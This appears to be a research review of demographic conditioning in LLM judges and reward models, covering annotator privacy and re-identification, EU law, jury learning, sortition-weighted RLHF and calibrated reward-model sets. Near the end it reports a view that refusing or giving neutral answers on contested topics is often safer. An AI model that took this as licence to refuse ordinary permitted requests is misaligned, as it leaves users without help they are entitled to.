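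The 50% benchmark is suited to simulating a survey, not to predicting what one person wants. If answers to a question vary within a group with variance σ², predicting the group's mean for everyone gives an expected squared error of σ². Using another randomly chosen member's answer as the prediction gives 2σ². A model that reproduced the variety of real people's answers without knowing who held which opinion would therefore look fairer on this measure but have twice the expected squared error of one that predicted the mean.

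Partial pooling pulls uncertain estimates towards an average for the same reason, and the best predictions should vary less when a profile is less informative. If a profile explains 10% of the variance within a group, the standard deviation of the best predictions is √0.1, or about 32%, of the real one. When given profiles, six of the seven models had standard deviations between 49% and 75% of the real ones. If demographics explain as little of the variance in these answers as they do in most text ratings, those models' predictions varied more than the best predictions would, and some of that variation was error.

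Other findings that the paper presents as signs of stereotyping are ambiguous in the same way. The larger Llama and Qwen models homogenised more people than the smaller ones, but they also predicted more accurately when given a profile. When the researchers added true statements about each person's values to the profile, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate rose from 81% to 93%. An ideal predictor would have a rate near 100% unless it knew almost everything about a person, so a higher rate could mean better predictions.

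The last column gives better evidence of false beliefs. A model with accurate group averages would have a ratio of 1, however much it homogenised the people within each group. QwQ-32B exaggerated the differences between groups by 77%, and three other models did so by 40% or more. GPT-5.1 homogenised almost as many people as Qwen2.5-72B but did not exaggerate group differences, so the two errors can occur separately. A ratio of 1 would not prove that a model is right about groups, because it measures the size of the differences and not their direction.

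Profiles made Qwen2.5-7B's predictions worse, yet the model still homogenised 69% of respondents. The researchers take this as proof that pursuing accuracy does not cause homogenisation. The result does show that the model used the profiles badly. But its homogenisation rate depended significantly on group membership for only three of the six attributes, so some of the homogenisation may come from giving cautious, middling answers to everybody.

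### What conversations restored

The conversations reduced homogenisation in all seven models, most in GPT-5.1, but this did not lead to better predictions of individuals. Five models were less accurate with a conversation than with a profile, and four were less accurate with a conversation than with no information.

This happened because a language model wrote the user's side of each conversation from the demographic profile, without the person's survey answers. The conversations therefore contained invented personal details but no new evidence about what that person believed. If those details moved a model's judgments away from the group average, any movement towards the real person's views would be by chance.

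One check used 80 real PRISM conversations rather than invented users. Three of the four models tested gave answers significantly further from group averages when they saw the conversation instead of a profile. The check measured only this distance, not whether the answers were closer to the participants' own views. The stronger evidence for using a person's history comes from studies of past ratings and choices, which tested predictions against what the same people did next.

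Flattening is an error in a model's estimate of a group when the model is more certain than the group's disagreement justifies. Survey tests that accept a single answer per person cannot detect this error. If 60% of a group would choose an option, a model that assigns it a probability of 60% and a model that assigns it 100% both give that option as their answer.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* measures how widely a judge spreads its probability across five ratings, from 0 when all of it is on one rating to 1 when all five are equally likely. Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27. A judge as certain as the instruction-tuned models treats women as more alike than they are when it rates a comment on which women disagree. Neither figure is an error by itself, though, because some texts deserve a confident rating.

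### From prompted judges to trained reward models

All these comparisons concern prompted models. They apply most directly when a developer uses an LLM judge instead of a reward model, or uses an LLM judge to generate preference pairs for a group that is hard to recruit. In the second case, the judge's stereotypes would enter the training data as if they were the group's own preferences.

A reward model trained on real annotators' labelled choices can correct errors in its initial predictions. Suppose it starts out predicting that 70% of women prefer the warmer of two answers, when 55% do. Its average loss on women's choices is 0.738, and learning the true share would lower it to only 0.688. Because this difference is small, a few dozen choices could easily fail to reveal the error. The correction will be least reliable for groups with few annotators, which are also among the groups that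 prompted judges most often misjudged.

Some of the errors would not affect a reward model's preferences, because a uniform shift in a group's scores cancels out when two answers are compared. The false gender gap in average offensiveness therefore does not prove that the model would predict false preferences. Errors that vary from text to text can change the predicted preference, and the low correlations that Amin and colleagues found for differences on individual comments suggest that such errors are common.

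Flattening also works differently in a trained reward model, because the loss penalises predictions that are more certain than a group's choices support. The later training of the chat model can still flatten the group.

In audits of existing reward models, adding a group label usually moved the models' judgments further from the group's opinions. Those models had not been trained on preferences with such labels, so it is unclear how much that training would reduce the mismatch.

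A developer could test whether group names add to a reward model's errors by training the same model twice, once with ordinary labels such as "woman" or "Muslim" and once with meaningless codes such as "group 5". Both versions would learn from the same choices, but only the first could draw on what the language model associates with the words. If the first version predicted larger false differences between groups when tested on the choices of new members, the extra error would come from the group names.

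## Privacy costs of collecting identity labels

All of these tests, like demographic conditioning, depend on group labels that can expose the people who supply them. The risk is greatest for people in very small groups, which are also the groups a model can learn least from.

### Who bears the cost

Collecting identity labels first puts annotators' privacy at risk. PRISM participants each spent about 70 minutes on the task and were paid £9 an hour. The public dataset links their age, religion, ethnicity, birthplace and marital status to their conversations on subjects such as abortion. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the people whose feedback makes RLHF work usually do not share in the profits.

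Users take a longer-lasting privacy risk than annotators, because a conditioned system needs a user's label for as long as it adapts its answers. It may also store that label with everything the user types. If the system infers the label instead of asking for it, the user may never find out what it guessed. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that participants liked inference less than methods based on what they had said or rated.

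Fleisig and colleagues note that in a country where a group faces serious persecution, annotators from that group may not be safe disclosing their identity. A dataset would then be missing some of the people that conditioning is supposed to help.

### How attributes combine to single people out

A dataset without names can still point to individuals, because attributes that are common separately can be rare together. Suppose 971 annotators, the number in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, each report one of two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education. The number of possible combinations, or cells, is

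$$2 \times 8 \times 3 \times 3 = 144$$

If the annotators were spread evenly, each cell would hold about seven of them (971/144 = 6.7), so anyone who knew these four facts about an annotator could narrow the search to about seven records.

PRISM has more people, but they come from far more countries. Its table of birthplaces names 74 (the usual figure of 75 seems to count "prefer not to say" as a country). Dividing participants further by three genders, six age bands and eight levels of education leaves few or no people in many of the groups.

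| Facts known about a participant | Possible combinations | Average participants in each |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 500 |
| Gender and age band | 18 | 83 |
| Gender, age band and country of birth | 1,332 | 1.1 |
| Gender, age band, country of birth and education | 10,656 | 0.14 |

The United States and the United Kingdom account for 630 of the 1,500 participants' birthplaces. Another 23 countries have only one participant each, so birthplace alone is enough to single out those 23 people among the participants.

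Even when a dataset leaves out country, people in small demographic groups are easier to identify. If PRISM's attributes were independent of each other, its published shares would imply about 63 white men aged 25 to 34 with a bachelor's degree, but only 0.7 Black women aged 65 or over with a graduate degree. Those four attributes would not single out any of the men, but they would have about an even chance of singling out a woman who fitted the second description.

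Even when an annotator's attributes are unique in a dataset, an attacker usually has to merge the nameless file with another source, using the columns the two share, to learn the annotator's name. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018) describes this pattern in its account of a research competition that used data on American families. The merge fails if thousands of people outside the dataset share the annotator's attributes, unless the attacker already knows that the annotator took part.

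The pool of crowdworkers from which annotators are recruited can be very small. When Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM, Prolific had only 16 fluent English speakers in Iceland and 15 in Luxembourg. In some countries they gave up balancing the sample by gender because, with so few workers, it would have compromised participants' privacy.

Finer labels may predict preferences better, but they also leave fewer people in each group, which makes annotators easier to identify. *Beyond Demographics* suggests that some of the gain in accuracy can come from recognising individual annotators. A developer who adds attributes until annotators become unique therefore sacrifices their privacy for accuracy that will not carry over to users. There is a real trade-off between privacy and accuracy for labels that are both sensitive and informative about large groups, such as political affiliation on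 political questions.

### Attacks on published data

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) showed how an attacker could rebuild individual records from published tables, match them to a second database by census block, sex and age, and learn each person's race and ethnicity. People with a unique combination of attributes were most at risk.

*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) had disputed what such results mean. It compared the Census Bureau's attack with a "non-attack" that also inferred race and ethnicity by combining prior knowledge with released data. The question is whether an attacker has learned something from a person's own record or has only made a good guess. Anybody can guess that a resident of an all-white block is white, or guess an annotator's opinion from the group average. The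 2023 study found that for vulnerable people, the high precision came entirely from their own data being in the tables.

Free text gives an attacker more identifying information than a table does. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) demonstrated a re-identification attack on scientists whose interview transcripts Anthropic had published with their consent. PRISM contains similar material, including 8,011 conversations and a description of each participant's values (44 words on average). Zhang and colleagues report that 44% of annotations in Community Alignment include a written explanation of the choice.

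Nobody seems to have published an attack on annotators' demographic labels. This is only weak evidence that the labels are safe, because few researchers may have tried and PRISM's terms of use forbid such attacks.

### What dataset makers publish and promise

Developers can choose how much to release. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels:

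1. a single verdict on each text, usually by majority vote;
2. the share of annotators who gave each verdict;
3. every annotator's own verdicts, under an anonymous code;
4. the same verdicts with the annotator's demographics.

They urge developers to publish individual verdicts, and to add demographics "when viable to do so responsibly".

PRISM is at the fourth level. Its consent form told participants that the data would become public, and that their gender, age, nationality, religion and short written answers could identify them. They could answer "prefer not to say" to any demographic question and had 14 days to withdraw their data by email. The dataset's terms also allow later removal requests, which Kirk and colleagues promise to complete within 30 days of verifying the person's identity. Removal does not affect copies that other people have already downloaded or models they have trained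 on the data.

Software searched participants' writing for identifying details, but it looked only for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 pieces of text, and researchers who read them found no personal information. The software would not have flagged a participant's mention of an unusual job in a small town, even though that could identify them.

PRISM participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, producing 264 distinct entries for ethnicity and 137 for religion. The researchers sorted these into a few broad groups for analysis, but the groups don't make participants harder to identify because they also released the original wording. *PRISM-X* then added a second round of opinions to the profiles of returning participants, with their consent.

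Community Alignment averages about 720 annotators per country, so its country label reveals much less about an annotator than PRISM's does, although the dataset combines that label with five others.

*A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about how similar faces look, includes each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity. All the annotators agreed to publication. The dataset uses random codes in place of their identifiers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website, so that nobody can use those identifiers to connect them to their other work. But the combination of attributes might still identify some of them.

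In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) list questions for dataset makers to answer in writing. They recommend telling annotators how the data will be stored and published before they accept a task, especially if the task asks for demographics. They also ask whether annotators can withdraw later.

One worked example is an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. Its makers merge demographic categories until no annotator has a unique combination, and they decide case by case who gets access. Both precautions go further than PRISM's. Merging doesn't fully protect annotators, though. If everyone in a demographic group gave a tweet the same rating, an attacker who knows that someone belongs to the group can learn that person's rating without identifying their record.

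The imaginary annotators cannot withdraw their ratings, because the makers keep no link between people and answers. This protects annotators if the data leaks but also takes away their control. The example also mistakenly has the makers tell annotators about steps to prevent anyone from linking responses to demographics, even though they publish every response with the annotator's demographics. In a real consent form, that would mislead people about the main risk they were accepting.

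### European law on sensitive labels

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify people, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 9 does not cover age, education or country of residence, but these are still personal data and need an ordinary legal basis. The United Kingdom kept this rule after leaving the EU.

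A dataset may still fall under the GDPR after a developer replaces names with codes. The regulation treats data as personal if somebody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and a developer who keeps the list connecting codes to people clearly can.

The most relevant exception is explicit consent to one or more specified purposes. Another covers scientific research if EU or national law allows it with suitable safeguards. A company that relies on consent must let people withdraw it at any time, so a 14-day withdrawal window like the one on PRISM's consent form would not be enough on its own.

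Inferred labels probably count as sensitive data too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It held that naming an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied. By the same reasoning, a system that infers a user's religion from chat history is processing sensitive data even if the user never mentioned religion.

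Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act separately allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to process sensitive data in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

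The Act does not mention reward models, but training one on sensitive labels would probably fall outside this permission, for three reasons:

- A general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system.
- The biases in question are those likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. Adapting the tone of an answer to a user's presumed taste is a different purpose.
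- A conditioned system needs users' labels for as long as it operates, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete them.

A developer could argue that minority erasure is itself a bias that needs correcting. That argument would better support a one-off test of whether a model serves religious minorities badly than permanent conditioning on religion, for which explicit consent looks like the most realistic legal basis.

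In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 4a of the AI Act would replace Article 10(5) and extend the permission to other AI systems and models, where necessary and proportionate. The permission could then cover chatbots, which are not usually high-risk, but the purpose would still have to be detecting and correcting bias.

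The Commission also proposed a new GDPR exception for sensitive data in AI development. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found, so the exception would help with sensitive details that end up in training text by accident, but not with labels collected on purpose. Commission proposals become law only when the European Parliament and the Council adopt them, often with changes, so developers need to check the current wording of both laws.

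### The case for collecting labels

Without demographic labels, nobody can see which groups a model fails. Prabhakaran and colleagues examined a dataset in which 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. The majority judgment agreed very poorly with the judgments of about a third of them. Anonymous annotator codes were enough to reveal this, but finding out which groups were affected required demographic data.

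Average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This difference was statistically significant, while differences by gender and politics were not. It was also small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26), so most of the disagreement was between individuals. A developer would need identity labels to discover either the group difference or how small it was.

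The argument does not extend to the smallest groups in the same dataset. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, including four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, two Middle Eastern people and one non-binary person. Labeling these seven people made them easier to identify but provided no reliable information about their groups. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues used toxicity data with a similar problem, in which only one of 5,002 people has their gender recorded as "other". They comment that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and may violate the annotators' privacy.

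If a label applies to only one or two annotators and the developer cannot recruit more people from that group, it is better to merge the label into a broader category or leave it out of the published data.

Detecting a failure also requires much less data than conditioning does. An auditor needs labels for a test sample rather than every user, can store them separately from other records, and can publish group averages instead of individual ratings. Checking one attribute at a time keeps the groups large, but the auditor may miss failures that affect only a combination of attributes, as in the sleep apnoea model that did worse for older women.

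### Ways to expose less

Developers can ask fewer questions, since a few well-chosen ones predicted toxicity ratings as well as full demographics did. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest indirect questions. For example, which social media a person uses may correlate with their age but does not establish it. They warn that such substitutes may introduce their own distortions.

A user's label could stay on their own device. The company's server would send several answers, and a small reward model on the phone would use the label to choose which one to display. This takes more computing, because the server has to generate answers that are never displayed. It also leaks information, because the phone has to send the server its choice when the user continues the conversation, and a long series of these choices could reveal the label.

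Another option is to add noise to the labels. Suppose the survey software records an annotator's true answer to a yes-or-no question about group membership 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. A member is then only three times as likely as a non-member to be recorded as a member, so nobody can be sure from the record whether a particular annotator belongs to the group. This is a simple form of differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much released data can reveal about one person.

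Noise also blurs group differences. In the earlier example with two equally large groups, 60% of P and 40% of Q prefer the formal answer. Among people recorded as members of P, the share would be

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

and among those recorded as members of Q it would be 45%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 10. A developer who knows the error rate can double the measured gap to correct for this. But doubling the gap also doubles its random error, so the developer would need four times as many annotators for the same precision.

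The loss is much worse for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of annotators, its correctly recorded members are 1.5% of the sample, while outsiders wrongly recorded as members are 24.5%. Only about 6% of the people with the group's label would belong to it. This much noise would protect a small minority but make its preferences almost impossible to learn.

Developers can also identify each annotator only by a code, without using demographics. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had models learn one vector for each annotator and another from the labels that annotator had given. On four datasets with more than 50 annotators each, this improved performance by 4% to 17% while adding less than 1% to the models' size. They see leaving out demographics as a way to protect privacy. However, they tested the models on the same annotators they had trained on, so the results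 do not show how well the method would work for a new user.

Identifying annotators by a code does not guarantee that their demographics stay hidden. Deng and colleagues found demographic differences between clusters of annotators with similar learned vectors. *A Review of Anonymization for Healthcare Data* (2021) describes how an attacker who knows some patients' demographics can train a model to predict the other patients' demographics from the remaining columns in the dataset.

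The same attack on annotators' choices would often be inaccurate, because a label that only weakly predicts a choice is hard to infer from that choice. But hundreds of choices together provide more evidence, and the prompts people write themselves may reveal the label much sooner.

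## Using demographic labels to decide who is counted

Developers can also use annotators' demographic labels to decide whose judgments count, rather than give the reward model a label and have it predict a user's preferences. This suits decisions that must be the same for everyone. For example, a forum either removes a comment or leaves it up, so separate scores for each group of readers would not determine whether to remove it. Users don't have to reveal their demographics, but annotators do, and the legal limits on holding that data still apply.

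### Jury learning

Training on majority verdicts already creates a kind of jury, though nobody chose its members. In the 2021 toxicity ratings, that implicit jury was 74% white. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a designer choose the jury instead:

1. A model with vectors for annotators and their groups learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts a customer's ratings.
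2. The designer fills 12 seats by description, for example six conservatives and six liberals.
3. The system randomly draws annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts each one's rating and averages the 12 ratings.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

Ratings run from 0 to 4, and a comment that averages 1 or more counts as toxic. Suppose a comment attacks a group that has three of the twelve jury seats. Jurors from that group rate the comment 3, and the other nine rate it 0.2. The average is 0.9, so the comment stays up. With a fourth seat for the group, the average rises to 1.13 and the comment comes down. The software can search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, which shows the designer how much the verdict depends on the allocation. Designers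 can also vary the seats by topic, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women.

On 5,000 new comments, the average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.90 points for a standard model, 0.81 for a jury model given only annotators' groups, and 0.61 for the full model. Most of the improvement came from information about the individual. Gordon and colleagues did not test individual vectors without group vectors, so the labels may have added little to the full model's predictions, as Orlikowski and colleagues found on the same data in 2023. The designer still needs the labels to select jurors by group.

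The full model's error also varied less between groups. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the full model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. Recognising individual annotators undermined some of the earlier evidence for group labels, but it is harmless here because every juror comes from the dataset. On 550 comments with ten ratings each, the full model's predicted average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

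Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the implicit jury. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided annotators more than usual.

That figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the comparison also changed the prediction model. A jury with the dataset's own demographic mix would also have reversed some decisions, and the paper does not report how many.

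Some seats can also be filled by only a few people, because the toxicity data include so few non-binary annotators. The software does not fill seats from a group with too few annotators, but even when there are enough, they may still not be typical of their group. The software does show each juror next to the rest of the group, which at least makes disagreement within the group visible.

A later method, the layered design in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, predicted average ratings at least as well as jury learning. Its clearest gains were on chatbot safety, and it trained about twice as fast.

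### A panel drawn by lot

Citizens' assemblies choose members by sortition, a lottery among volunteers that fills quotas for groups such as women or people without a degree. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable preference pairs.

The panel had quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its target, so a target of 50% allowed 45% to 55%. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. The LEXIMIN algorithm then assigned each valid panel a probability of being drawn, making the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

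Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. "Hard Panel" draws one panel and trains only on its members' choices. "Soft Panel" keeps everyone's choices but weights each person by their chance of selection:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

Here L_i is the average DPO loss on person i's preference pairs, π_i is their chance of being selected, and k is the panel size. Someone with a 50% chance counts five times as much as someone with a 10% chance. The result equals the average Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

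The comparison included a Llama model without fine-tuning, one trained on all the pairs, and one trained only on pairs from 230 US participants whom PRISM's makers had selected as representative. To score the models, Sana and colleagues used 75 rules for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the rules and ranked the five models' answers. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The number of passes is calculated from the training details.

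| Training data | People | Pairs | Passes over the data | Average number of rivals beaten (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| Representative US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All pairs, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, Hard Panel beat training on all pairs 61.8% of the time, and Soft Panel beat it 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

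Representativeness probably doesn't explain most of the gain, although Sana and colleagues credit it. They prove that Soft Panel gives every demographic group the same average influence as the lottery does. If the demographic mix explained the gain, Soft Panel should have performed nearly as well as Hard Panel, but it barely beat ordinary training. Even that small advantage may have another source, because ordinary training counts every pair equally and so gives more influence to people with many pairs, while Soft Panel does not.

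Repetition may explain part of Hard Panel's lead. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data repeated it more often. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps, until their weights had changed about as much as the other models' had, and the ranking stayed the same. But the Hard Panel model was still trained on each pair about 12 times. The researchers did not include the natural control, a random panel of 145 people without quotas. They also drew only one panel, so the result may depend on who happened to be on it. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, despite the US quotas.

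No people judged the answers. The rules also represent one shared standard, so the scores cannot show whether members of any minority preferred the answers they received.

### What quotas leave out

Quotas on single attributes do not ensure that combinations of those attributes are represented. If a panel of 100 must include 50 women and 20 people under 30, it can meet both quotas without including any young women. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) raises this problem. Quotas for every combination are impractical, because six attributes with three values each produce 729 groups, far more than the number of seats on a typical panel. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) mentions a compromise, which is to set joint quotas for a few combinations, such as gender and race. For panels that are redrawn regularly, *Temporal Panel Selection in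 Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) suggests giving small groups seats over a series of panels.

The choice of lottery matters too. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out that LEXIMIN and similar algorithms draw from only a few panels. They designed an algorithm that picks at random from all valid panels, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to include more combinations of attributes. They were also more likely to meet the quotas for one attribute, such as age, by chance when de Azevedo and Gölz dropped those quotas.

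Better lotteries still depend on choosing the right attributes. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,151 people in the UK which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Demographic similarity mattered, but political alignment mattered more, as did views on climate change when the assembly's subject was climate. They then used LEXIMIN to draw panels from these respondents. Panels with quotas for demographics and political party matched the respondents' levels of climate concern no better than simple random samples. Panels with a quota on climate concern itself matched those levels much better.

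Demographic quotas had little room to improve on random sampling in this test, because a random sample already resembles the pool it comes from. Quotas have more to correct when the pool is skewed, as PRISM's is. But the result fits the evidence on chatbot preferences, where people's concrete requests about answer length predicted their choices better than demographics did. A developer who wants a panel with varied preferences about length should probably recruit people based on those preferences.

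Proportional representation among annotators doesn't prevent minority erasure either. In the earlier example with groups M and N, the chat model would learn to give everyone answer A even if N's share of the annotators matched its share of the population. N would need more than half the weight to change that, and then M would get the answer most of its members like less.

### Voting with personal reward models

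How a jury combines its members' preferences can matter as much as who sits on it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system in three stages:

1. Developers learn a small set of shared reward components from many people's choices. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these components, so it takes only a few numbers to store.
2. The chat model writes several different answers to a prompt. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.
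3. As values change, developers ask new people a few questions and fit only their weights, leaving the components fixed. The new people then join the pool of jurors.

Freedman has implemented only a demonstration of this. It uses six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity, as fixed components instead of learning them from data. The jurors are simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She set their typical weights by hand, and the system estimated each juror's weights from 20 simulated comparisons. Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers and rated them on the six concerns. Freedman also proposes learning the components from real choices, finding a principled way to select jurors and choosing the most informative questions, but she has not yet done any of these.

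The estimated reward models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the jurors' true weights did. The centuries preferred different answers largely because of the weights Freedman chose, as she acknowledges, so the effect of the voting rule is more informative. Juries with ten members from each century considered whether women should have the same rights as men. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, the answer that won most often was that God had set men over women. Under Borda count, the most frequent winner was a compromise, gradually extending the vote to women who had served in wartime. The 16th-century jurors mostly agreed with one another, which probably helped their favourite under instant-runoff voting, while the compromise did better under Borda count because lower rankings also counted.

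The outcome also depended on which jurors were drawn. Across 200 random juries with the same mix of centuries, the most frequent instant-runoff winner won 67% of the time on women's rights but only 41% of the time on marriage. Thirty jurors were too few to represent such divided groups reliably, even though every group had its exact share of seats.

For the third stage, Freedman proves a limit on how far a jury can fall behind a changing population. If the jury keeps everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, and values shift by at most δ between rounds, then

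$$\text{error} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Keeping five rounds of jurors instead of one reduces sampling error by including more people, but it adds up to 2δ of error from outdated values. The 2δ limit covers only values that the fixed components can express. Changing the weights could not represent a new concern that none of the components captured.

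### Keeping disagreement without labels

A vote still produces one winner. The sets of reward models that Halpern and colleagues train without identity labels preserve disagreement instead. They call a set pairwise calibrated if its weighted votes on each pair of answers split as the annotators' choices do. Their measure of error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\big]$$

where p̂ is the models' share and p* is the annotators'. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A. A single reward model that simply picks A has a share of 100%, so its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. If three out of four equally weighted models prefer A, the share is 75% and the error falls to 0.0025.

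Halpern and colleagues proved that, however many annotators there are, some set of k models has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). For 25 models that is 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. In practice, they train one model at a time to correct the error left by the previous ones. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had lower error than any single model that always picks one side could achieve. The annotators in one of these datasets were models. The method needs several judgments of each pair, which rules out training on PRISM.

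Calibration does not show which preferences occur together in the same person. Suppose annotators split evenly between formal and informal answers, and also between short and long ones. One set of models could pair a preference for formal answers with one for short answers, and informal with long. Another set could pair formal with long and informal with short. Both sets would be perfectly calibrated, but they describe different people. Matching the share of annotators who prefer each answer in a pair also does not guarantee the right share of first choices among three or more answers.

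A developer could show users several models' answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request. Random choice, like training with a β of 1, ignores who is asking, so people get their preferred answer less often overall, although those in the minority sometimes get theirs. Halpern and colleagues think that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting public opinion.

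A set of models can still leave out a small minority. If 2% of people reject an answer that everyone else prefers, a set that leaves them out has a squared error of only 0.0004 on that pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove the models that differ most from the rest with only a limited loss of calibration. They intend this to exclude extreme views, but it could equally remove a small group with unusual and harmless tastes. A developer would need identity labels for at least a test sample to find out whether that had happened.
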